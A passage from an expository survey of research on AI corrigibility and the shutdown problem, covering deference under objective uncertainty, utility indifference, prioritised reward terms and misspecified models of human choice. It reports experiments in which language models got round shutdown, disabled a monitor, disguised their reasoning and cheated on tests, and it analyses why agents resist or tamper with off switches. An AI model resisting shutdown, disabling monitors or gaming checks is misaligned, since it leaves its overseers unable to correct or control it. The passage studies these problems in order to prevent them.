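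With enough independent data from a fixed source, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues derive bounds that hold only with a certain probability.

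Neither proposal is ready to use. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs calculations that are infeasible in general, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to produce training data about harm. Both also require the truth to be among the hypotheses from the start. If it is missing, the guardrail's posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. If none of these predicts the harm, the worst plausible case will look safe.

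## The case that deference has to be built in separately

Critics of assistance games think that a missing hypothesis is also dangerous in machines that defer because they are uncertain. Several of them have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The critics argue that such a machine will stop deferring once it expects to settle its doubts by itself, even if it will settle them wrongly. Designers would then have to give it a reason to accept shutdown that does not depend on what it has learned about its objective.

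### The option of staying on to learn

The standard statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. It describes a machine that considers three objectives, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine believes that people know which objective is right and would pursue it fairly well if the machine shut down. It comes to favour U₁, and when it starts acting on U₁, its programmers move to switch it off. The machine infers that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 50% each.

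Suppose that a score of 1 is the best the machine could achieve if it knew the right objective, and that pursuing a wrong objective scores −0.5 (all the scores here are invented). Its options are then worth:

| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Switch to U₂ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Switch to U₃ | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
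| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn more, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the machine had no way to avoid being switched off while it learned, it would choose to shut down. People achieve only 60% of what a well-informed machine could, but they know which objective to pursue, and here that matters more than skill. The objection is that the machine usually can avoid being switched off, gather evidence about the objective until nothing more is worth learning, and then act on the result. This option's score of 0.95 allows for the time it takes and a small chance of error. It could still beat shutting down even if learning went much worse. A machine that ends up with the right objective with probability q scores q − 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.6 from shutting down once q is above about 73%.

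A machine that can foresee being better informed later has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning. *The Veto Variable* notes that the researchers who designed the off-switch game accept this for machines with other sources of information.

### Why leftover doubt does not help

According to Arbital, the machine loses its reason to shut down if a designer tries to keep it uncertain, for instance by making it believe that no observation will ever distinguish U₂ from U₃. People score 0.6 in the table because they do one thing if U₂ is right and another if U₃ is right, so the machine can learn which is right by watching them. If they did the same thing in both cases, that action would have to be fairly good under both objectives. A more capable machine could then probably find an action that is even better under both, and that action would score higher than shutting down.

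Uncertainty about the objective is no more useful if the machine doesn't treat human behaviour as evidence about it. The machine then has no reason to think that people know the right objective, and once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible, as if that average were a fixed objective.

Changing the prior is difficult for the same reason. Suppose the programmers discover that the machine's prior will lead it to a target they don't want. A new prior would lead it to a different target, which is worse by the standards of the old prior, so the machine resists the change just as a machine with a fixed objective would resist a new objective.

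Arbital suggests research into a machine that expects its own conclusions about the objective to be wrong, even after taking that expectation into account. This resembles a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Any argument for going to one city is therefore also evidence that he should go to the other. A machine with similar doubts about all its own plans might see shutdown as the only safe choice, but it is not clear that any decision theory produces this behaviour.

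### Whether the fault lies in the prior

In the table, staying on is also good for people. If U₂ or U₃ is what they want, they get 0.95 instead of 0.6, and the programmers were wrong to try to switch the machine off. The danger arises when the right objective is missing from the candidates, or when the machine learns the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it asks for their favourite colour, and when they say red, it fills the universe with red paperclips.

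In an exchange that the post reproduces, Russell replied that the fault lies in the prior, because a machine could become certain of such a bad objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He also argued that the learned objective does not have to be perfect. If pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the value they would get from the true one, they would probably still do much better than by their own efforts.

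Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered that a machine stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects the machine's average objective at that point to be far from human values under any learning rule that people can now state. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the outcome being nearly as good, which is a stronger condition than the objective being nearly correct. An objective that leaves out only one thing people value can still lead to disaster if a powerful machine sacrifices that thing.

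The reply about priors is right about where the error enters. If the true objective is among the candidates, the machine's resistance harms people only when it is mistaken about the facts, which can happen with any design. But the critics want corrigibility to keep people safe without relying on a good prior, even if nobody has worked out how to teach a machine human values. Uncertainty about the objective does not provide that safety. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help either, because the prior partly determines what the machine counts as a mistake.

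The two sides can agree that a machine with a lot left to learn has good reasons to ask and wait. Anyone who thinks full updating is a long way off, or research on human values can keep ahead of AI capabilities, can reasonably treat uncertainty as a stopgap.

Another reply is that a machine that really has learned human values doesn't need to defer, and that demanding permanent deference from it is unreasonable. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce such a machine, but if its designers had made an error in the rule, the machine would not let them fix it. The designers would also need to know that the machine had learned the right values, and a machine that had settled on the wrong ones could be just as confident.

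A machine whose list of hypotheses omits the truth might still notice that something is wrong. If it is sure that people will welcome its plan and they react with horror, it should suspect that a hypothesis is missing, because that is a more likely explanation than chance for an event it had given odds of one in a billion. For this to help, the machine must be able to add new hypotheses. It must also find the horror surprising, which it won't if it already believes that people often panic.

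### How a machine interprets the off switch

Russell also applied the off-switch game to the option of staying on. Gathering evidence is an action, and people might object to it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. For example, the machine could be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If people press the switch while the machine is only observing, it should lower its estimate of 0.95.

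How much the machine should defer to people depends on its model of them. Suppose it assigns a 2% probability to staying on being harmful, gives that outcome a score of −0.5, and expects people to press the switch in 90% of such cases. If it also expects them to press the switch 20% of the time when staying on is harmless, a press raises the probability of harm to only 8%. Staying on is then worth 0.83, so the machine resists. If it instead expects them to press the switch only 0.5% of the time when staying on is harmless, a press raises the probability of harm to 79%. Staying on is then worth −0.19, so the machine shuts down.

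In this example, the machine accepts shutdown if it expects a false alarm rate below about 6%. Russell's reply therefore works for people who rarely stop a harmless machine, but not for overcautious ones.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that critics have shown that machines are likely to resist shutdown when resisting would be catastrophic. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. A machine that cares about human preferences also has a reason not to defy people, even if its values are imperfect. Thorstad compares such a machine to his dog, who doesn't always do what he wants but drops what is in his mouth when told to. The argument depends on how much the machine cares about human preferences, and the critics worry about machines that have learned those preferences badly.

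Thorstad also discusses experiments with language models. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply. These were 2025 models, and nobody measured their uncertainty about the objective. The results show that direct instructions about shutdown can greatly reduce resistance, though not in every model.

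### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is one of the oldest methods that do not rely on objective uncertainty. It addresses the problem that a fixed reward for shutting down is either too low or too high. Let a be the value that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, b the value it expects if someone does, and p the probability of a press. Ordinarily, it expects

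(1 − p)a + pb

so it gains by lowering p whenever a is greater than b. The designers now add compensation of a − b after a press, and the agent expects

(1 − p)a + p(b + a − b) = a

The probability p has disappeared, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

But an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to maintain or repair it. Nayebi adds that indifference does not make the agent honest or ensure that any agents it builds will accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game as an improvement on indifference because their robot has an incentive to keep its switch working.

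Compensation can also give the agent a new reason to tamper with the button. Its expected value is now a, the value it expects if nobody presses the button. Suppose its project is equally likely to earn 10 or nothing, so a is 5. If the agent rigs the button to go off whenever the project is failing, an unpressed button means the project is succeeding, and a rises to 10. The agent would give up as much as 5 points to do this. Designers could avoid the problem by basing the compensation on how the same project would have gone without the press, but the agent would then have to work that out correctly.

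### Separate terms in order of priority

Nayebi gives the agent five separate terms, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing the prospects of a range of other objectives, which discourages irreversible actions.
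5. **Task:** an ordinary reward between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the terms, and the weights have to be far enough apart that a lower term can't outweigh a higher one. For example, let B be 10 and the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. By doing so it could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 145 in all, so it always waits. (Switch access doesn't affect the comparison as long as waiting leaves the switch as it was.)

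In a single round, the agent therefore waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions, and only then pursues its task. The proof does not assume that the person is reliable or that information is divided in a particular way, because the person's judgement affects only the task term.

The disadvantage is that the agent asks for approval every time, so a self-driving car of this kind would wait for a toddler's permission. Corrigibility alone also doesn't make an agent beneficial. Nayebi proves a net benefit if shutting down at the start does no harm and the person stops every action they should expect to make things worse. These conditions come from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023).

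A real system would have to learn the five terms and would make some error. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most a constant times that error. With the weights above, the constant is about 3, so an error of 0.1 points, on a scale of several hundred, gives an upper bound of 30% on the failure probability. Larger weights can reduce the constant, but they also magnify errors in the terms they multiply.

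The theorem for many rounds covers very few agents. One of its conditions requires the safety margin for low impact to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the first four weights, where γ is the discount factor. That margin is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1 and γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the previous one, while designers usually choose γ close to 1. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the error by more than 11,000 over five rounds.

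Nayebi also proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility if the agent can replace its rewards with larger ones. The five terms add up to a single reward, so the agent must be unable to tamper with the safety terms. Otherwise it would have an incentive to replace them with larger rewards. If an attacker changes the safety terms, no general test can determine whether the agent will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

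Finite weights work only if the task reward has a limit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead gives infinite priority to obeying shutdown instructions. Whether the person says "shut down" or "don't shut down", the system prefers to comply, however valuable the task. It uses its preferences about the task only to choose between options that comply equally well.

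If an uncertain agent gave infinite priority to lowering its probability of disobeying a shutdown order, cutting that probability from two in a billion to one in a billion would outweigh any amount of useful work.

### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes how an agent's existing objective scores its actions. In one example, a robot has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A detour passes a button that disables these requests. Suppose the tile triggers a request 40% of the time, and reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 by the detour.

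If the robot can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses them. If the designers ban refusal, it takes the detour, because 9 is more than the 6 it can expect from the direct route. If they pay it a large reward for accepting, it keeps returning to the tile to trigger more requests. The transformation avoids all three results:

1. The robot gets a free way to refuse updates, including shutdown, so it has no reason to waste time on the button.
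2. The designers score each action by the value the original objective would expect if the robot refused updates, even when it accepts them.
3. They add a small bonus for accepting, such as 0.1.

| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 6 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It receives its score when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and it does not value later scores. It therefore gains nothing by protecting or tampering with its objective.

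Hudson proves that the new objective makes the agent accept updates, and that until the first update request the agent performs as well on its original objective as it did before. The proof requires that the original objective place no value on its own survival and that an action's effects not depend on which objective the agent has. An extension discourages the agent from building other agents that refuse updates, but the designers must know which actions would create them.

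The agent chooses its actions as if nobody will interrupt it, so it might start carrying a piano downstairs even when it expects to be shut down halfway. The scores also depend on accurate predictions of what would happen if it refused. The agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so carries no penalty, so Hudson advises designers to attach at least a small penalty to interfering with the update channel.

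In simple grid environments, ordinary training almost never produced the intended response to shutdown requests, while the transformation usually did. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating on the tests. A monitor would shut a model down if the model's reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. When told that their goal was to pass and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When Hudson gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

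The models still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. Hudson described the new goal only in the prompt, so the experiment shows that models can follow the description, but not that training would make this behaviour last.

### Removing preferences about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from being shut down. His proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care about tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that has received no request, and that a request could change both the agent's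 beliefs and its preferences.

An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short run and a longer one will prefer whichever becomes slightly better. Thornley therefore suggests that the agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. Its preferences would then be incomplete, because it would not rank runs of different lengths, even as tied, however good or bad they were.

Suppose an agent earns 5 points if people stop it after an hour and 20 if it runs all day. They will stop it after an hour with a probability of 90%. By spending one point, it can cut this to 10%:

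| | Stopped after an hour | Runs all day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 6.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 4 (10%) | 19 (90%) | 17.5 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists. Thornley's agent compares 5 with 4 and 20 with 19. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't resist. This also requires a rule that the agent never accepts a loss to make one length more likely than another. The rule gives no protection if resisting involves no loss or also makes the agent more productive.

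According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents of this kind in grid environments. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But Thorstad shows that the loss in performance has no upper limit. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses between them at random averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure would still give both agents a perfect score for usefulness, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

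Hudson also objects that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. With a minute left before shutdown, it might start a week-long job instead of handing over its work.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, rejects combining corrigibility with other final goals. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an AI system's overriding objective should be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. The system would do useful work because those people asked for it. It would keep running only because that helps them, so it would have no independent reason to resist shutdown.

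*0. CAST*, Harms's overview of the idea, warns that training a system to be corrigible as one of many desirable properties is probably a mistake. The other goals would give it reasons to avoid correction. For example, a system that also wants to cure a disease has a reason to resist correction that would delay the cure. Nayebi's weights are meant to settle such conflicts, but a trained system might not learn the weights its designers intended.

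Harms's proposal has less evidence behind it than the others. In October 2025, Harms told the interviewer Wilbin that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs. Designers would also have to define empowerment so that the system can inform people without manipulating them, and the line between informing and manipulating is hard to draw. Hudson warns that corrigibility lets the people in control of a system redirect it from broad social benefit to narrow private interests. That risk is greatest when the system has no values of its own to limit what they can do with it.

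### Combining deference with a learned objective

Most of these methods can use an objective learned from people. In Nayebi's design, the task term can be an ordinary RLHF score. Benavoli and colleagues place their shutdown rule inside an assistance game, so the machine can stay uncertain about the task while the instruction to shut down takes priority. Ryan Carey combines the two more simply, by adding a hard-coded shutdown command to assistance games. Thornley's agent could use a learned objective to rank runs of equal length. Utility indifference can also use a learned objective, though an error in the learned values would carry over into the compensation.

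Hudson's transformation can start from almost any objective, including a learned one, but an uncertain objective needs an adjustment. The transformation normally assumes that the original agent would rather refuse updates. An agent that is unsure what people want may prefer to accept them, because a request to update is evidence about what people want. Hudson accounts for agents that sometimes want updates by scoring each action with the value of accepting or the value of refusing, whichever is higher.

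Harms's approach rules out a learned objective as a second final goal. The system would still need to learn what its controllers want, and would have good reason to ask when unsure, but it would use what it learned to carry out their instructions.

In these combinations, uncertainty about the task gives the system a reason to ask questions and to avoid harm before anyone intervenes. The separate, built-in shutdown rule is for cases where the system has learned the wrong objective and is confident about it. People still have to notice the error and press the switch, and the system could do a great deal of damage before they do.

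## What happens when the machine's model of the person is wrong

A machine that confidently pursues the wrong objective usually started from a wrong assumption. Every system that infers what people want assumes a set of candidate objectives and a model of how people choose, and Bayes' rule can't correct either assumption if it is wrong. Recent designs, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still depend on both.

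### Obeying an order or inferring its purpose

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how much these assumptions matter. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Each action has features, such as its cost and duration, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the person knows the weights, θ. The person is noisily rational, meaning they are most likely to give the best order but may give a worse one. Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that always obeys.

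If the robot's model is right, its autonomy advantage is never negative. The robot computes a posterior over θ from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Following the latest order is always an option, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It obeys every order only if the person never errs. With enough orders, the robot learns θ and follows only the optimal ones. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

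Exact Bayesian inference often takes too much computation, so many robots would instead use the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable, without any prior. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using this estimate takes the same actions even if its model is wrong about how often the person errs. If its model treats the person as twice as erratic as they really are, the inferred weights are twice as large, and doubling every weight doesn't change which action is best.

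A robot with a prior lacks maximum likelihood's protection against a wrong error rate, because the assumed rate determines how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior. Suppose the flight assistant has a prior of 40% for price and 60% for time, and the customer has booked one cheap flight. The assistant recommends the cheap flight next time if it assumes a β above about 0.37, and the middle one if it assumes a lower β. A maximum-likelihood assistant recommends the cheap flight for any positive β. Using a prior, which is optimal when the model of the person is correct, can therefore be more fragile when that model is wrong. But maximum likelihood protects only against a wrong error rate, and it still requires that the person be noisily rational and that the robot have the right features.

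### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues tested wrong feature sets in simulations with ten actions and ten features. They drew the person's weights and the features of every action from standard normal distributions. They set the person's β to 2. A higher β in their paper means a less reliable person, so their 2 corresponds to 0.5 in the flight example.

Robots whose model of the person included irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct set. They still earned more than a robot that always obeyed, and after enough orders their advantage was as large as possible. Robots whose model was missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than they would have by always obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

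A robot disobeys when its model leaves out a feature the person cares about, because it treats choices based on that feature as mistakes. Suppose a coffee robot assumes that its owner's enjoyment rises or falls steadily with cup size, so that a small is worth −w, a medium 0 and a large w. The owner orders 20 mediums and one large. No value of w makes a medium better than both other sizes, so the robot can explain the mediums only by assuming that the owner chooses almost at random. With β = 1, the best fit is w = 0.07, and a robot acting on this estimate always serves a large. If the designers add a feature for how far a cup is from medium, the robot learns to serve mediums.

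Milli and colleagues also designed a test for missing features. It uses the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot always follows the first order it receives, as long as some set of weights would make that order the best action.

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each of these orders, it works out which action it would have chosen if that order had been its only evidence.
3. If its choices match nearly all the orders, it starts to act on its own estimate of θ.
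4. If they don't, it concludes that its features are probably wrong and keeps obeying.

In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The coffee robot would fail the test, because no set of weights makes a medium the best choice. But a robot with nearly as many features as actions almost always passes. With ten actions and at least nine features, each action is the best choice under some set of weights, unless the actions' features happen to line up exactly. A robot that lacked one of the ten features would therefore pass whatever the person ordered. In the simulation, one feature in ten usually makes little difference to the reward, but in practice the missing feature could be the most important.

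Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another way a robot with a wrong model can pass the test. Suppose a person keeps ordering a good action, but the robot represents that action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts every order correctly, stops obeying after the trial period and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders indefinitely while its test still shows a perfect fit.

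### A minus sign that should not be a plus

Carey also designed a series of games in which the reward function itself may contain a mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of games, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus:

| Action | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
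|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it rates the risky action higher for both values of θ, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. If the person orders the safe action, the robot treats the order as a mistake.

In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these games loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Games with θ = 0 contribute at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the average, and games with θ = 1 and a working robot contribute at most 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. The best average the person can achieve is therefore 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the robot never had the error. With these payoffs, the game is worth playing only if the probability of the error is below about 6%.

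Now suppose the person can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, nothing changes, because it expects to get at least 2 by continuing. Carey therefore considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action every time and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. A working robot gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0, for an average of 0.9. A person who also allows the risky action whenever θ is 0 would average 1.45.

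The hard-coded rule stops working if the robot can avoid the place where the shutdown order takes effect. The faulty robot's model allows for human error, so it assigns a small probability to the person shutting it down by accident. If a detour removes that risk without lowering the robot's reward, the robot takes it, and the game is a losing one again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a working robot then shuts itself down. A simple form of utility indifference worked when the detour slightly lowered the robot's reward but failed when the detour slightly raised it.

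Carey chose the payoffs, so the games don't show how often real errors would be this harmful. They do show why the guarantee of Milli and colleagues doesn't apply. That guarantee requires the correct posterior, which a robot with the wrong reward function never reaches, however many orders it receives. A wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same problem. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, so it still works when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

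### When a shutdown order means something else

A robot can also misjudge what an order means because the real situation has different rules from its model. The off-switch game ends after the robot considers one action, so rejecting that action has the same result as shutting down the robot. In a longer game, the two results are very different.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. The robot proposes action A, and a person who never errs tells it to switch off. The robot infers that A is bad, but it hasn't asked about action B, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 per round. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes B in the next, it has a 50% chance of earning 5 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, or 247.5 on average. It therefore disobeys the order and stays on, even though its beliefs about A are correct.

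Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. A person who dislikes A but might approve of something else can tell the robot to wait, so the robot can treat "switch off" as evidence that none of its other actions are worthwhile either. Small changes to the rules like this one can restore or remove the robot's deference.

Longer tasks create a second difficulty, because people make more mistakes judging long, complicated plans. A robot that underestimates these mistakes will trust bad approvals, while one that estimates them correctly has less reason to defer. Asking about one small step at a time makes each judgement easier but takes a lot of the person's attention. Some steps are also too small to judge, since few people could tell from a single line of machine code whether a program is dangerous.

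The failures in these longer games are often mild because the robot tends to wait or ask about something else, whereas the robot with the sign error does exactly what the person rejected. Designers should therefore worry more about a robot that misunderstands the objective than about one that stays on to ask another question.

### Why more data may not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a machine cannot learn both what people want and how they make mistakes from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

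In the noisily rational model, for example, the probability of a choice depends only on β × score. So a customer who likes low prices and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like one who likes high prices but has a β of −1 and therefore tends to choose what they want least. No number of bookings can distinguish between the two. Designers normally rule out the second customer by assuming that β is positive, but the bookings can't confirm that assumption.

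Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that doesn't work here, using the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation as their measure of simplicity. Several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- Everything the person does is exactly what they want, including every apparent mistake.
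- The person always does what they want least.

A program that reproduces a person's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of these absurd explanations. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, experiments on anchoring have found that people's offers for goods depend on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate such effects from what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the sensible explanation more complex than the absurd ones. They do show that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the complexity almost unchanged, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's objective from its opposite.

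Machines may still be able to learn what people want despite this result. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or a mistake, and that a machine needs some of these assumptions too. They call them normative assumptions, because a machine can't derive them from observation alone. It then matters how accurate these assumptions have to be.

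If the machine's model of how a person chooses is exactly right, the remaining ambiguity about the person's objective is often harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) found that many reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. But if the person really is noisily rational, all the reward functions that fit perfectly rank every possible policy in the same order, at least in the environment where the machine observed the person, so the machine could use any of them there.

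Errors in the model of choice remove this guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors three standard models can tolerate:

- A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors at all.
- The noisily rational model still ranks policies correctly if only β is wrong. If the machine needs only the best policy, it is enough that people take the best actions most often.
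- A third model, maximum causal entropy, in which people pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as possible, ranks policies correctly if only the weight on randomness is wrong.

None of the three tolerates a mistake about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to.

A machine that assumes the wrong discount rate can misjudge what a person wants, even when the person makes no mistakes by their own standards. Suppose someone chooses between a snack now, worth 1, and a cooked dinner in two hours, worth 3. They discount rewards by half for every hour of delay, so the dinner is worth only 0.75 to them now, and they take the snack. An assistant that assumes a discount of 10% per hour infers that the dinner is worth at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Later, when it can serve either the dinner or a sandwich worth 1.5 with no delay, it serves the sandwich, although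 the dinner is worth 3. Seeing the person choose the snack again and again would only make the assistant more confident in its wrong estimate.

Skalse and Abate first asked whether the learned objective would rank policies exactly right, which is a very strict standard. They expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a similar ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error instead, on a scale where 0 means that two objectives rank all policies identically. They found that very mild errors in the model of choice can lead to very large errors in the objective.

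These are worst-case results. A model fails if even one pair of possible objectives leads to a large error, and that pair might never arise in practice. Prior knowledge about which objectives are plausible could rule it out. A nearly correct model of people therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct objective, but the results don't show how large the error usually is.

### Whether there is an objective to find

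So far, this section has assumed that the person has a true objective and that the machine has trouble identifying it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that there may be no such objective. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it either ranks any two outcomes or scores them as equal. If some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, no reward function describes what people value.

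A person who can't rank two options doesn't necessarily value them equally. Suppose someone can't decide between law and music and chooses each half the time. If they valued the two equally, they would choose law once offered a slightly better-paid law job. But they may still choose music over that job half the time, even though they would always choose the better-paid law job over the ordinary one. No set of scores fits all three patterns. If each pair appears equally often in the machine's data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that the person prefers the better-paid law job to the ordinary one 82% of the time and to music 68% of the time, when the true figures are 100% and 50%.

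Spizzirri credits assistance games with representing uncertainty, but points out that this uncertainty is only about which utility function a person has. They can't represent doubt about whether the person has one. Describing values as a utility function is itself a claim about values, and data about behaviour can't justify it.

He also objects that a capable system changes the world in ways that make old concepts ambiguous. Designers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the training data don't distinguish between the two. The designers could hardly have listed this missing feature, because the distinction mattered only after the system had changed.

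The argument is weaker against a machine that doesn't need a complete ranking. An assistant could keep a set of objectives, act when one option is better under all of them, and otherwise leave the choice to the person. Spizzirri replies that such methods only postpone the problem. When the machine has to act, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask someone, and asking about every decision isn't practical. This is a serious problem for a system that makes thousands of decisions on its own, but it matters much less for an assistant helping with the career choice, which the person should make. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

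He also considers regular retraining, which he thinks helps but doesn't go far enough, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. He wants systems whose concepts, as well as their estimates, can change through contact with people. He acknowledges that whether anyone can build such a system is an open question.

### Larger hypothesis sets and tests of fit

The most direct remedy is to include more possibilities in the robot's model. Carey's faulty robot would behave well if it allowed for the possibility that its formula has the wrong sign. Suppose it gives this a probability of 1% and expects the person to give the wrong order 0.5% of the time. When the person orders the safe action, the probability of a sign error rises to about 50%. The expected value of the risky action then falls to about −11, so the robot obeys. A small doubt is enough here because the order would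 be very unlikely if the formula were correct.

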